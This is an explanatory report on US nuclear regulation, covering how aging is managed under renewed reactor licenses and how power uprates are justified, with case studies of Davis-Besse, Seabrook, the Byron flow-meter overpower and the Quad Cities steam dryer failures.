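Revision 1 also drops one-time inspections for parts protected by control of water chemistry, fuel oil or lubricating oil. Owners make these inspections shortly before the new term to confirm that a slow form of aging isn't happening. The staff had reviewed operating experience in seven applications and found no significant problems, and the plants already sample these fluids regularly. The change seems reasonable, though fluid samples give only indirect evidence about the metal. Revision 1 no longer recommends that owners inspect certain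 parts whenever other work exposes them, because the planned samples should be enough. The case for dropping those inspections is weaker, because they take little extra work and sometimes covered places that nobody had chosen to sample.

The revision also corrects some weaknesses in how owners interpret results. At Indian Point, an owner proposed a one-time inspection of a pipe repair only about five years old, although the method assumes 50 to 60 years for aging to appear. Revision 1 rules this out. It also tells owners not to compare a fire-water pressure test only with the previous one. The standard calls for an investigation after a 10 percent drop, so a system that loses 5 percent between tests would never trigger one, even after its pressure had fallen 23 percent over five tests.

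### Davis-Besse and the failure to act

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, a pressurized-water plant in Ohio, found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Leaking water had left boric acid, which pressurized-water reactors use to control the chain reaction, and the acid had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel. Across an area of 20 to 30 square inches, only the thin stainless steel lining remained to hold the reactor's pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and the workers found the cavity by chance.

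The NRC and the industry had considered this possibility in 1993, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. They knew that nozzles could crack and that boric acid corrodes steel, but they agreed that someone would notice a leak before it did serious damage. Signs of a leak did appear. During the 2000 refueling outage, rust-colored boric acid covered part of the vessel head, and the NRC's resident inspector received a photograph of it. Fine rust had also been clogging the filters of radiation monitors. The plant's owner had a boric acid corrosion program but did not completely clean the head and inspect the bare metal, and it had put off cutting larger openings that would have made this easier.

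In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner obtained an extension to mid-February 2002. The plant then stayed shut for two years. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

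Davis-Besse was only about 25 years old, so this was not a failure of license renewal. But its owner had the kind of program that renewal relies on, the mechanism was well understood, and inspectors could have seen the damage. The NRC later made regular examinations of vessel heads mandatory, which addresses the missed inspections, but a list of program elements can't ensure that an owner who sees rust will shut down the plant to find the source.

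### Seabrook and the unexpected reaction

Concrete at Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant that began commercial operation in 1990, developed alkali-silica reaction, a form of aging that the owner thought it had ruled out. Alkalis in cement react with certain kinds of stone in the concrete to form a gel, which absorbs water, swells and cracks the concrete. Engineers have known about the reaction since 1940, and Seabrook's builders had tested their stone for it, but the tests of the time could miss stone that reacts slowly.

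The owner, NextEra, identified the reaction around 2010 when it examined concrete from damp underground walls for its renewal application. Visual inspection could find the cracks, but establishing their cause required examining samples under a microscope. NextEra later found that the swelling had also deformed whole structures, which the original design calculations did not allow for.

NextEra paid for tests on large reinforced concrete beams at the University of Texas. The beams kept their strength as they swelled, because the steel inside restrained the expansion. In March 2019 the NRC approved a method based on these tests and renewed the license to 2050. NextEra must keep measuring the expansion because the tests support the method only up to the amount of swelling they covered.

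C-10, a local citizens' group, objected that the laboratory beams did not represent Seabrook's concrete. A licensing board upheld the approval in August 2020 but added four conditions to tighten the monitoring. The case is mildly encouraging about renewal, since preparing the application revealed the problem. It is less encouraging about programs that look for a fixed list of mechanisms, because the reaction had been occurring for years at a plant whose records listed the stone as safe.

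### What is uncertain beyond 60 years

In 2014 the NRC and the Energy Department published the *Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment*, or NUREG/CR-7153, to find such surprises in advance. Panels of experts scored how likely each material in a plant was to degrade in its environment over 80 years, and how much was known about that degradation. Degradation that was likely but poorly understood became a research priority. The main concerns were the reactor vessel and its internals, concrete and electrical cables.

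The best evidence of how materials age comes from closed plants, because laboratories usually have to imitate decades of aging in months. PNNL (2017), a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with help from NRC research staff, covers how to harvest material from these plants.

Higher radiation doses could cause more cracking in the reactor internals, further loss of toughness, and swelling as tiny voids form in the steel. Researchers tested heavily irradiated plates from Zorita, a Spanish reactor that closed in 2006, and found little swelling and toughness broadly in line with earlier data. These results make a sudden change in the steel's behavior less likely, but they don't show when individual bolts will crack.

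Neutrons can make the stone in concrete near the vessel swell and crack the cement around it. Few plant samples have received a high enough dose to show how severe this damage becomes in a real wall. In July 2025 the NRC published a study of how radiation affects the bond between concrete and its reinforcing steel. Revision 1 of the GALL report now also covers radiation damage to the steel supports under the vessel, and owners must evaluate that damage plant by plant.

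For cables, the main question is whether aged insulation would still work in the steam of an accident. Tests on cables from Zion and from Crystal River in Florida have mostly found less aging than the original qualification tests assumed, because the cables had operated in milder conditions. But Zorita, Zion and Crystal River each ran for less than 40 years, so researchers can use their materials to correct the models for year 80, but not to observe the condition of a cable or wall at that age.

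### Promises and license conditions

Critics object that the NRC renews licenses based on programs that don't yet exist or have produced no results. New York State made a version of this argument against Indian Point, saying that Entergy's application did not adequately manage aging in the vessel internals. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Indian Point's Baffling Bolts*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that Entergy amended the application to add a commitment. The Commission has held in other cases that a commitment to a program matching the GALL report can be enough, as long as the staff verify the match.

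The NRC replies that it can enforce these promises. The conditions of a renewed license require the owner to complete the promised work by set dates, generally before the new term begins. NRC inspectors check a sample of the programs at the plant before the term begins and return some years into it. The bolts at Indian Point support the agency's case because the inspection that found them was a renewal commitment, as Entergy (2016) told the NRC. Entergy carried it out more than two years before the NRC granted the renewal.

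The reply is stronger for tasks with a clear end, such as replacing a part or completing an inspection, than for the quality of a program over decades. It also depends on close attention from NRC staff, and the guidance has narrowed the focus of their review. Under the NRC's 2017 *GALL-SLR Report*, staff were to focus partly on existing programs that an owner had enhanced to match the catalog. The 2025 edition keeps the focus on exceptions and on programs unique to a plant but leaves out enhanced programs, even though an enhancement is often a promise to improve a program later.

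Turkey Point 3 won't begin the last 20 years of its license until more than 12 years after the NRC approved them, so many of its final inspections will come long after the decision they support. Opponents can challenge the inspection plan at a renewal hearing, but they have no automatic right to another hearing when the results arrive.

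## Small power uprates from better measurement

To renew a license, an owner shows that an aging plant can keep running safely at its existing power. A power uprate raises that power, so the owner needs enough safety margin to cover the increase. The NRC divides uprates into three classes, which differ mainly in where that margin comes from.

| Class | Usual size | Source of the margin | Work on the plant |
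|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2 percent | The allowance for error in measuring reactor power | A better flow meter |
| Stretch | Up to about 7 percent | Spare capacity in the original design | New instrument settings, no major modifications |
| Extended | Up to about 20 percent | New analysis and new equipment | New turbines, pumps, generators or transformers |

According to the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates*, the upper limit for a stretch uprate depends on each plant's spare capacity. The agency therefore classifies a 6.3 percent increase at Monticello as an extended uprate but a 7 percent increase at Millstone 3 in Connecticut as a stretch uprate.

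### The 102 percent rule

Since 1974, the conservative method in Appendix K has set the reactor's assumed power at 102 percent of the licensed limit. The owner of a plant with a limit of 3,000 megawatts thermal analyzes the accident at 3,060 megawatts, so the result still applies if the true power is 2 percent higher than the instruments show.

The owner then installs a flow meter that cuts the total uncertainty in measured power to 0.4 percent. The highest limit *P* that the old analysis can support is now given by

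$$1.004 \times P = 3{,}060$$

which makes *P* about 3,048 megawatts. The owner can apply to raise the limit by 48 megawatts, or 1.6 percent, and the analyzed accident stays the same.

Comanche Peak in Texas was the first plant to do this. The NRC exempted it from the 2 percent allowance and in September 1999 approved a 1 percent power increase for Unit 2. Other owners were likely to ask for the same exemption, so the agency changed the rule. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets any owner use a smaller allowance that matches the proven accuracy of its instruments, though 2 percent remains the default. Most uprates of this kind have since been between 1.4 and 1.7 percent. An owner may also keep the power unchanged and use the freed allowance for something else, such as accepting a lower flow from the emergency pumps.

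### How a plant measures its power

No instrument measures a reactor's heat output directly. Neutron detectors follow it from moment to moment, but they drift, and operators have to recalibrate them against a heat balance. In a pressurized-water reactor, the balance compares the water entering the steam generators, called feedwater, with the steam that leaves:

$$Q = \dot{m} \times (h_{\text{steam}} - h_{\text{feedwater}})$$

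*Q* is the power, *ṁ* is the mass of feedwater flowing in each second, and the two *h* terms are the heat content of a kilogram of steam and of feedwater. Each kilogram typically picks up about 1.8 megajoules, so a flow of 1,667 kilograms a second means 3,000 megawatts. If the meter shows that flow but the true flow is 1,700 kilograms a second, the true power is 3,060 megawatts, and the error has used the whole 2 percent allowance. Operators adjust the reactor until the calculated power matches the limit, so a meter that reads low leads them to run the reactor above it.

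The traditional meter is a venturi, a narrow section of pipe. Water speeds up and loses pressure as it passes through, and the size of the pressure drop gives the flow. Deposits build up in the venturi and increase the drop, so the meter reads high and the plant runs below its limit. Nuclear Engineering International puts the lost output at 0.5 to 3 percent.

Ultrasonic meters don't foul in this way, and US plants have used two designs. The Caldon meter times pulses of sound that cross the pipe diagonally, some with the flow and some against it. For a path of length *L* at an angle *θ* to the pipe, the speed of the water is

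$$v = \frac{L}{2\cos\theta}\left(\frac{1}{t_{\text{with}}} - \frac{1}{t_{\text{against}}}\right)$$

The speed of sound cancels out, which helps because it changes with temperature. Several parallel paths sample the flow at different distances from the pipe wall.

The other design, Westinghouse's Crossflow, sends sound straight across the pipe at two places a known distance apart. Eddies in the water alter the first beam and, a moment later, the second in nearly the same way. A computer finds the delay that best matches the two signals, and the distance divided by the delay gives the speed of the eddies. Converting this to the average speed of the water requires a calibration factor, which depends on the pattern of flow in that pipe.

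Owners can use these meters to seek a higher license limit, which requires NRC approval, or to correct for a fouled venturi and return to their existing limit. The second use, called power recovery, needed no NRC review as long as the agency had approved the type of meter.

### Whether anything is lost

Supporters say these uprates don't reduce safety margin, and this is true for the calculated accident. The analysis starts from 3,060 megawatts both before and after the uprate, so the calculated peak cladding temperature stays the same distance below the 2,200 °F limit.

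The reactor does run at higher power, though, and any real accident would start from that higher power. The NRC expected the peak cladding temperature to rise by about 15 °F for each 1 percent increase in power, or about 24 °F in this example. That is small compared with the other conservatisms in Appendix K, which by the agency's account add hundreds of degrees. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that better meters make a plant safer because its true power is less likely to exceed the analyzed power. The NRC didn't accept this as a general rule and said that an uprate might reduce the overall margin, "albeit probably only slightly".

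The purpose of the 2 percent is also unclear. The original rule included it "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which implies there were others. The NRC searched the records of the 1970s hearings and found no derivation of the figure. The staff's proposed text had mentioned only instrument error, and nobody had recorded why the wording changed. One industry witness had connected the extra power with maneuvering the reactor. The agency concluded that the allowance was solely for measurement error, but a missing explanation is weak evidence that the drafters had nothing else in mind. According to the NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*, the ACRS complained in 1999 that the impact of the margin reduction "is not being considered in the context of this rule change".

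More seriously, the plant can no longer tolerate a bad meter. The next table gives the example plant's true power when its instruments show it exactly at its limit.

| Error in the reading | Old limit, 3,000 MW | New limit, 3,048 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 MW | 3,048 MW |
| True power 0.4 percent higher | 3,012 MW | 3,060 MW |
| True power 2 percent higher | 3,060 MW | 3,109 MW |
| True power 2.62 percent higher | 3,079 MW | 3,128 MW |

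*The accident analysis covers true power up to 3,060 MW.*

The old allowance covered any measurement error up to 2 percent, whatever its cause. The new one is valid only while a single device works as its supplier says. If the meter is that accurate, the owner has removed an uncertainty, but if it is less accurate, neither the accident analysis nor anything else covers the extra error.

### Byron and Braidwood

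The 2.62 percent error in the table comes from Byron 1. Byron and Braidwood are similar plants in Illinois, each with two pressurized-water reactors. In spring 1999 their owner installed Crossflow meters at both for power recovery, without asking for a higher power limit.

Test data showed that with the new meters Byron 1 would produce more electricity than its counterpart at Braidwood, and nobody could explain why. The owner began using the meters at Braidwood but waited about a year to use them at Byron. In May 2000 it began using them there too, assuming they were accurate, though the difference was still unexplained. According to an inspection report (NRC 2005), the difference in output appeared immediately. The NRC approved a 5 percent stretch uprate for all four reactors in May 2001, but Byron 1 could not use all of it. Many of the plant's other instruments suggested that the reactor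 might already be running above its limit.

Exelon, which owned the plants by then, investigated several times. In February 2002 engineers from another part of the company noticed that Byron was using up its fuel at an unexpected rate. Byron stopped applying the meter's corrections, then resumed when the company's fuel specialists judged the rate to be within the predicted range. In March Exelon reviewed the meters with their supplier and found that they were working as designed. In October Exelon did another evaluation and could not find the cause of the difference. It concluded that Byron was within its license, but acknowledged that its own evaluator disagreed.

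NRC inspectors at the site weren't convinced and asked headquarters for help. After meeting with the agency in January 2003, Exelon planned a new test. The company put an additional Crossflow meter on the large pipe that feeds the four branch lines, where the reading should equal the sum of the four branch readings. The readings agreed at Braidwood 1 in May. At Byron 1 in August, they differed by 1.572 percent, more than twice the permitted 0.70 percent. Exelon stopped using the meters at Byron, reported the problem to the NRC, and reduced output by 32 megawatts electric at Unit 1 and 22 at Unit 2.

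Exelon first estimated that Byron 1 had exceeded its power limit by about 1.5 percent and Byron 2 by about 0.6 percent, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003). It then measured the flow with a radioactive tracer. The results matched the old venturis' readings and showed that the additional meter on the large pipe was also reading low. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) raised the worst-case figures to 2.62 and 1.88 percent, or about 94 and 67 megawatts of heat. The reactors had run above their limits at times between May 2000 and August 2003.

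The comparison in August had revealed only part of the error because both sets of readings came from the same type of meter. Two meters with the same bias give matching but wrong readings. Braidwood 1 had passed the same comparison, yet in March 2004 its owner reported that the reactor might have exceeded its limit by up to 1.07 percent, according to the NRC. The tracer test didn't share the bias because it relied on a different principle.

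Exelon first blamed the low readings on pressure pulses in the feedwater pipes, which added noise to the signals and distorted the calculated delay. But it called this explanation incomplete because the meter also read low on the large pipe, where Exelon had found no noise in the signal.

The overpower probably did little harm. Exelon repeated its safety evaluations at 102.62 percent plus another 2 percent for uncertainty, and every result met its limit. The NRC classed the violation as having very low safety significance. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own oversight body, was harsher. It called the overpower at Byron 1 a "significant event", as Crane (2004) told Exelon's employees in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*. Both judgments can be right, because an error that does little damage can still reveal poor decisions.

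In the NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits* (2003), the agency told Exelon it was concerned that resolving the matter in time had required NRC involvement. Exelon replied that its earlier reviews had been rigorous. It had done many reviews, but much of the work went into checking whether the company had installed and used the meters as the supplier specified. It had, but that could not show whether the supplier's method measured the flow in Byron's pipes correctly. Exelon also had less reason to doubt the meters because they let it sell more electricity.

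### The NRC's response to the meter

The NRC had approved Crossflow for general use in March 2000, accepting that it could achieve an uncertainty of 0.5 percent or less. Four years later, 30 US reactors used it, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*. Seventeen used it for power recovery and 13 for uprates. An error would be more serious in an uprate because the owner had already given up most of the 2 percent allowance. Fort Calhoun, which gave back its 1.6 percent increase that May, had planned to use the same type of meter.

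An NRC task group examined both designs in 2004 and left several questions open. In July 2006 the agency found that the Caldon meter had a sound technical basis, subject to one minor confirmation. In September 2007 it suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses. NRC (2007) lists the weaknesses, which included these:

- Westinghouse had assumed that a laboratory calibration would hold in a plant's pipes.
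- It had not adequately dealt with noise.
- It had not defined the flows and pipe layouts for which the calibration was valid.
- Plants did not regularly recalibrate the meter against an instrument traceable to a national standard.

In an internal note, *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, NRC staff also acknowledged that their own evaluations in 2000 "did not adequately address hydraulic considerations" and that Crossflow had led to overpower at six plants.

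The suspension didn't force existing users to remove the meter, but the NRC expected them to check that they still complied with their licenses. It justified this mild response on the grounds that a few percent of power has little effect on accident results and that the analyses are conservative. In 2000 it had cited the same conservatisms to justify allowing a smaller margin for measurement error. But in that rulemaking it had refused to let owners with an uncertainty above 2 percent use the conservatisms to offset the excess, which was sound because it prevented double counting.

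Byron and Braidwood eventually obtained measurement uprates. In February 2014 the NRC approved increases of 1.6 percent for all four reactors, this time with Caldon meters. During its review, the NRC checked that the plants had procedures for staying within the new limit.

### Stretch uprates

A stretch uprate uses some of the plant's spare capacity rather than a more accurate meter. Designers often gave pumps, heat exchangers and safety systems more capacity than the first license required. The new power is higher than the old accident analysis assumed, so the owner has to show that the plant still meets its limits at that power. The owner usually also changes the settings at which instruments trigger alarms or shut the reactor down.

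In August 2008, the NRC raised Millstone 3's limit by 7 percent, or 239 megawatts thermal, one of the largest increases in this class. In November 2021, the plant gained another 59 megawatts through measurement uncertainty recapture. The second increase came from a different source of margin, but its heat passes through the same equipment, and the first increase had already used some of that equipment's spare capacity.

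## Large power uprates and the loads that analysis missed

An extended uprate usually needs more capacity than the plant's original equipment can provide. Owners typically replace the high-pressure turbine, rewind or replace the generator, and install larger transformers, pumps and feedwater heaters. Most of this equipment only turns steam into electricity. The reactor vessel, the containment and usually the emergency pumps stay the same, so the owner has to show by analysis that they can handle the extra heat and flow.

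### What 20 percent more power changes

Vermont Yankee, a small boiling-water plant that ran until 2014, is a well-documented example. Its owner, Entergy, applied to raise the licensed thermal power from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The extra power would come mainly from spreading heat more evenly across the core, which would keep the hottest fuel within its limits. The table draws on *Vermont Yankee Extended Power Uprate* (2006), a letter from the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advising the Commission on the application.

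| What changes | Effect of the uprate | Entergy's response |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and feedwater flow | Rises about 20 percent | Run all three feedwater pumps instead of two |
| Steam bubbles in the fuel | More than in the tests that validated the computer codes | Add margin to a fuel limit until new measurements arrive |
| Decay heat | Heats the emergency water supply more | Count on containment pressure to help the pumps |
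| Pipe wear | Fast-flowing water may thin some pipes sooner | Inspect pipes; many vulnerable parts were already of resistant alloy |
| Time for operators to act | Shorter in some accidents | Retrain and test operators on a modified simulator |
| Vibration | Stronger forces on parts in the steam flow | Stiffen the steam dryer and monitor the steam lines |

An uprate can make a plant less tolerant of faults without exceeding any limit, as happened with the feedwater pumps. Before the uprate, two of the three pumps were enough for full power. After it, if any one pump failed, the plant would automatically cut power to a level the other two could support.

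The neutron dose to the vessel also rises. It can rise by more than the power does, because spreading heat across the core increases fission in the outer fuel, close to the vessel wall. The added dose is rarely the main obstacle to an uprate, since embrittlement increases more slowly at high doses.

### How the NRC reviews a large uprate

NRC staff review large power uprates using RS-001, the *Review Standard for Extended Power Uprates* (2003), which the agency still listed in 2026. A memorandum of the same title (Marsh, 2003), which sent a near-final version to the ACRS, set out three steps. A project manager first checks that the application is complete. Specialists then confirm that it covers every relevant topic and describes the plant's licensing basis correctly. Finally, they review each topic in detail and do some calculations of their own, though the approval has to rest on information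 the owner has formally submitted.

The guide divides the review into 13 areas: materials, mechanical and civil engineering, electrical equipment, instruments, plant systems, the containment, ventilation, the reactor and its accidents, radioactive releases, radiation protection, human performance, testing, and risk. Reviewers compare the plant with its own licensing basis. They may not use the guide as the sole reason for imposing a new requirement, which must go through the backfit rule.

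A checklist like this makes reviews more consistent, but, like an accident model, it covers only what somebody has thought of. The August 2003 version added a note about cracked steam dryers at Quad Cities because the dryer there had already failed twice.

### The Quad Cities steam dryers

Exelon owned Quad Cities, an Illinois plant with two boiling-water reactors. In December 2001, before RS-001 existed, the NRC approved raising each reactor's power by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts thermal.

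The steam dryer is a large steel assembly that removes water droplets from the steam. It has no safety function, but it must not shed pieces that could damage or block safety equipment. Before the uprate, the NRC did not require Exelon to inspect it for cracks, so nobody knows whether Unit 2's dryer already had some.

Unit 2 restarted in March 2002 and reached about 96 percent of its new power limit after nine days of tests. Its steam contained about 0.03 percent water, less than before the uprate, because Exelon had added perforated plates to the dryer. On 8 June the moisture rose to 0.30 percent, and power, pressure, water level and steam flow all changed unexpectedly. By 20 June the moisture was 0.74 percent. Operators returned to the old power level and ran the reactor for three more weeks. On 11 July they found large differences in flow between the steam lines and shut the reactor down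 because they could no longer be sure that safety systems would work.

A quarter-inch-thick cover plate had broken off the dryer, and some fragments had traveled down a steam line to the screen in front of a turbine valve. The plate had failed from high-cycle fatigue, the result of many millions of small stresses. Pressure waves in the steam were oscillating about 180 times a second, close to the plate's natural frequency. If they did so throughout the 12 weeks before the first symptoms, the plate went through more than a billion cycles.

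Exelon installed plates twice as thick, which changed their natural frequency. According to the NRC's special inspection report (2003), General Electric, the dryer's designer, had analyzed only the area around the broken plate. It had not modeled the whole dryer or examined in detail how the same vibration, or vibration at other frequencies, might affect other parts of it.

Unit 2 was back at its higher power on 23 July 2002, and the moisture stayed low for almost nine months before it began to rise again in spring 2003. When a sample on 1 May showed 0.317 percent, the plant's chemists blamed radioactive antimony in the sample and expected the readings to fall. On 28 May the moisture passed the limit of 0.35 percent that Exelon had set after the earlier increase, and operators reduced power. They shut the reactor down two weeks later. The thicker cover plates were intact, but a crack roughly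 eight feet long ran through the dryer's outer hood, and three internal braces had broken off.

While the reactor was still running, engineers at the plant had argued that the dryer was unlikely to shed large pieces because the cover plates were now stronger. They were assuming that the old problem had returned. Engineers at Exelon's corporate office suspected a new problem, which would make loose pieces more likely as the damage grew. The NRC's inspectors found that the company had approved continued operation without exploring the disagreement.

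This time General Electric modeled the dryer as a whole. It concluded that slower oscillations, below 50 cycles per second, had shaken the hood. Exelon replaced the damaged half-inch plates with one-inch plates. This lowered the calculated peak stress from 33,400 to 9,200 pounds per square inch, even after analysts multiplied the new figure by four to allow for the joints between thick and thin metal. But Exelon could not explain why only Unit 2 had failed.

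In October 2003 Unit 1 developed the same symptoms, and inspectors found that a piece of its dryer, about 6.5 by 9 inches, was missing. Exelon searched for the piece but did not find it. Marks on a pump suggested that the piece had passed through the pump and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The NRC (2004) reported that vibration had also damaged a relief valve and supports on the steam lines. The valve matters more than the dryer because operators use relief valves in an accident to lower the reactor's pressure so that the low-pressure emergency pumps can inject water.

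Exelon eventually replaced the dryers in both units and put instruments on Unit 2's. The measurements showed that the largest loads came from the standpipes, the short pipes that connect relief and safety valves to the steam lines. Steam rushing past their openings made them resonate, and the sound traveled back up the lines to the dryer. Earlier repairs had strengthened the parts that broke. Exelon now attached side branches to the standpipes, which removed most of the load by changing the standpipes' natural frequency and absorbing some of the sound. *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification and Load Reduction*, a conference paper by Exelon engineers, reports that vibration at full uprated power fell below its level at the original power.

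### Why scaling up from the old power missed it

The force of ordinary turbulence on the dryer grows with the square of the steam's speed, so a 17.8 percent increase in speed raises it by about 39 percent. An engineer can predict this from measurements at the old power. Resonance doesn't grow smoothly with speed. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010), John Hosler of EPRI compares it to blowing across a bottle, which is silent at low speed, sounds a tone within a narrow range, and goes silent again if you blow harder.

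Two frequencies have to match. A standpipe of length *L*, closed at the valve end, has a natural frequency that depends on the speed of sound *c* in the steam. Steam passing at speed *v* sheds eddies from the lip of an opening of diameter *d* at a rate that depends on *v*:

$$f_{\text{pipe}} = \frac{c}{4L} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{eddies}} = \frac{S \times v}{d}$$

*S* is found by experiment and is often around 0.4 for openings like these. Suppose the standpipe is 0.8 meters long and 0.15 meters wide, and sound travels at 490 meters a second. The pipe's natural frequency is then 153 cycles a second. At the old power, the steam moves at 50 meters a second and sheds 133 eddies a second, too few to excite the pipe. After a 17.8 percent uprate, it sheds 157 a second, close enough to the natural frequency to make the pipe resonate.

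Measurements at the old power would show little or no resonance in this pipe, so there would be nothing to scale up. An engineer who knew the pipe's dimensions could still have predicted the risk with the two formulas above. EPRI now recommends this check before any uprate. The formulas give only the speed at which a resonance is likely, and its strength is much harder to calculate.

Exelon attributed the first failure to "a lack of industry experience and knowledge of flow-induced vibration dryer failures". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), which quoted this explanation, took it as proof that the uprate had been an experiment on a working reactor. The group was right that nobody had established how the dryer would behave at the new steam flow, but the industry did have some relevant data. General Electric had put instruments on dryers at other plants, and the data showed strong oscillations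 both below 50 cycles a second and in the range that broke the cover plate.

Another reason, according to the NRC, was that owners and its own staff had paid less attention to parts without a safety function and to the smaller components of safety equipment. The ACRS had also worried about the higher flow, but John Sieber, a member, later recalled that the concern was mostly about pipe corrosion, not vibration and cracking.

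### Instruments, scale models and hold points

By 2010, according to Hosler, the NRC required detailed analysis and testing of the dryer for any uprate above 2 percent. Analysts use scale models of the steam lines to look for resonances, sensors on the lines to measure pressure waves, and computer models to calculate the resulting stresses on the dryer. Each step adds uncertainty. In the 2003 tests for Quad Cities, small changes in the piping shifted the frequency and strength of the resonance, and NRC inspectors concluded that the results could not predict either in the real plant. They also warned other owners against using the data for dryers of a different shape.

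At Vermont Yankee, Entergy calculated that the stresses on its dryer would stay below the level that causes fatigue. The ACRS judged the validation of Entergy's methods to be "poor" but still recommended approval, largely because Entergy would not rely on the calculation alone. It would raise power in steps, stop at several levels to read strain gauges on the steam lines, and reduce power if anything looked wrong. It also promised to inspect the dryer during each of the next three refueling outages.

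Raising power in steps, with hold points, helps catch resonance because gauges can detect a pressure wave long before the metal cracks. Without the gauges, this stepwise approach would be much less useful. Quad Cities 2 went through power ascension tests in March 2002, and its moisture readings were excellent for almost three months afterward. The inspections look for damage that builds up too slowly to be detected at any hold point.

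Critics also wanted Entergy to test the plant's response to a large disturbance, such as the sudden closure of the main steam valves at full power. Entergy, NRC staff and the ACRS considered such tests unnecessary because they would not directly check the systems that the uprate had changed. Entergy did agree to trip one of the pumps that supply the feedwater pumps, to show that this would not stop all feedwater. This test was sensible because the uprate left no spare feedwater pump, and the reviewers had identified a specific way all three might fail together. The argument against the larger tests is less persuasive after Quad Cities, where much of the damage was to equipment that the uprate was not expected to affect.

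### Evidence from the rest of the fleet

Later uprates have gone better. Vermont Yankee and Hope Creek in New Jersey both raised their power without replacing their dryers, and Hosler said in 2010 that the industry had seen nothing else comparable to Quad Cities. He said significant fatigue cracking of dryers was rare, although dryers sometimes develop stress corrosion cracks both before and after uprates. He also said most plants had seen little damage from wear in their jet pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling-water reactor, and few of the plants with significant damage had raised their power.

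This is an expert's summary from an industry-funded organization, with no event counts or comparison group. No public study appears to compare failures across the US fleet before and after uprates, or between uprated reactors and similar ones that kept their original power. *BWR Steam Dryer Alternating Stress Assessment Procedures* (2016), a Brookhaven National Laboratory report, includes a history of extended uprates at boiling-water reactors but focuses on the steam dryer. The Zion study covered many systems, but it used models instead of operating records.

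Such a study would be hard to interpret even with good records. Owners probably choose their better-run plants for uprates, and they replace old equipment at the same time, so an uprated plant might become more reliable despite its higher power. Plants also age over the years being compared.

The operating record so far is decent evidence that owners have learned to control dryer vibration, but it provides very little evidence about whether higher power has made severe accidents more likely. If 30 uprated reactors each ran for ten years without core damage, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an accident rate above about one per 100 reactor-years. The rates that concern regulators are at least a hundred times lower.

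### When emergency pumps depend on the containment

Vermont Yankee's uprate also led to a dispute about the emergency pumps. After a pipe break in a boiling-water reactor, steam condenses in a large pool of water inside the containment, and the emergency pumps draw from this pool. Higher decay heat makes the pool hotter. If the water gets close enough to boiling, bubbles form at the pump's inlet and collapse inside it. This is called cavitation, and it can reduce the flow and damage the pump. Engineers measure how far the water is from boiling there as the net positive suction head:

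$$\text{NPSH} = \frac{p_{\text{containment}} - p_{\text{vapor}}}{\rho g} + z - h_{\text{loss}}$$

The fraction converts the difference between the containment's pressure and the water's vapor pressure into a height of water, using the water's density *ρ* and gravity *g*. The pool's height above the pump, *z*, adds to the total, and friction in the pipes, *h*<sub>loss</sub>, reduces it. Heating the pool from 180 to 195 °F raises the vapor pressure by 2.9 pounds per square inch, which lowers the pump's available suction head by about 7 feet.

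The accident also raises the pressure in the containment, and an owner can recover the lost head by counting some of that pressure in the calculation. Before the uprate, Vermont Yankee's analysis assumed only normal atmospheric pressure. For the higher power, Entergy asked to count up to 6 pounds per square inch of extra pressure after a large pipe break, for a total of 56 hours. The pumps would then depend on the containment staying sealed.

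The containment and the cooling system are each supposed to work even if the other fails. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing after a pipe break. If the failures are independent, both fail in one break out of a million. If every serious containment leak also disables the cooling pumps, both fail in about one break out of a thousand. If the pumps need the extra containment pressure in only 1 percent of accidents, both fail in about 11 breaks out of a million. The added risk therefore depends mostly on how often the pumps would need that pressure.

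Arnie Gundersen, an engineer who testified for the New England Coalition, which opposed the uprate, considered the change unacceptable. He argued in an open letter that it weakened the plant's most critical safety feature, its ability to protect the public after a single failure (Gundersen, 2005). The state of Vermont also challenged the pressure credit before an NRC licensing board.

Entergy and NRC staff answered with less pessimistic calculations, in which the pool never became hot enough for the pumps to need the pressure. The ACRS had long opposed counting on this pressure in general but accepted it here. It found no practical modification that would avoid the need, and it noted that the containment is filled with nitrogen, which makes a serious leak before an accident unlikely. Four members, including the chairman, agreed with the approval but called the argument from relaxed assumptions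 "insufficiently conclusive". They pointed out that once an analyst replaces a few pessimistic inputs with realistic ones, nobody knows whether the result still covers all the possibilities. They wanted a full uncertainty analysis that gave the probability that the pumps would need the pressure and the probability that it would be available. They were right to ask for this, because the dispute was about how likely the pumps were to lack pressure they needed.

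The NRC approved the uprate, including the pressure credit, in March 2006. The broader dispute over the credit lasted five more years and delayed other applications. Borchardt (2011), in *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*, put the staff's case to the Commission. The NRC had advised against relying on accident pressure since 1970, at the ACRS's urging, but it had never applied this advice to plants that already relied on it, and it had later allowed exceptions. By 2011, 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 position. These included 60 pressurized-water reactors, many of which count only the vapor pressure of the hot water itself.

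| Question | ACRS | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Must the barriers be independent? | Yes, this is basic to having several of them | No regulation requires it |
| Should the owner analyze the risk? | Yes, for each plant, including fires, earthquakes and operator errors | No, because a general study found the risk very small |
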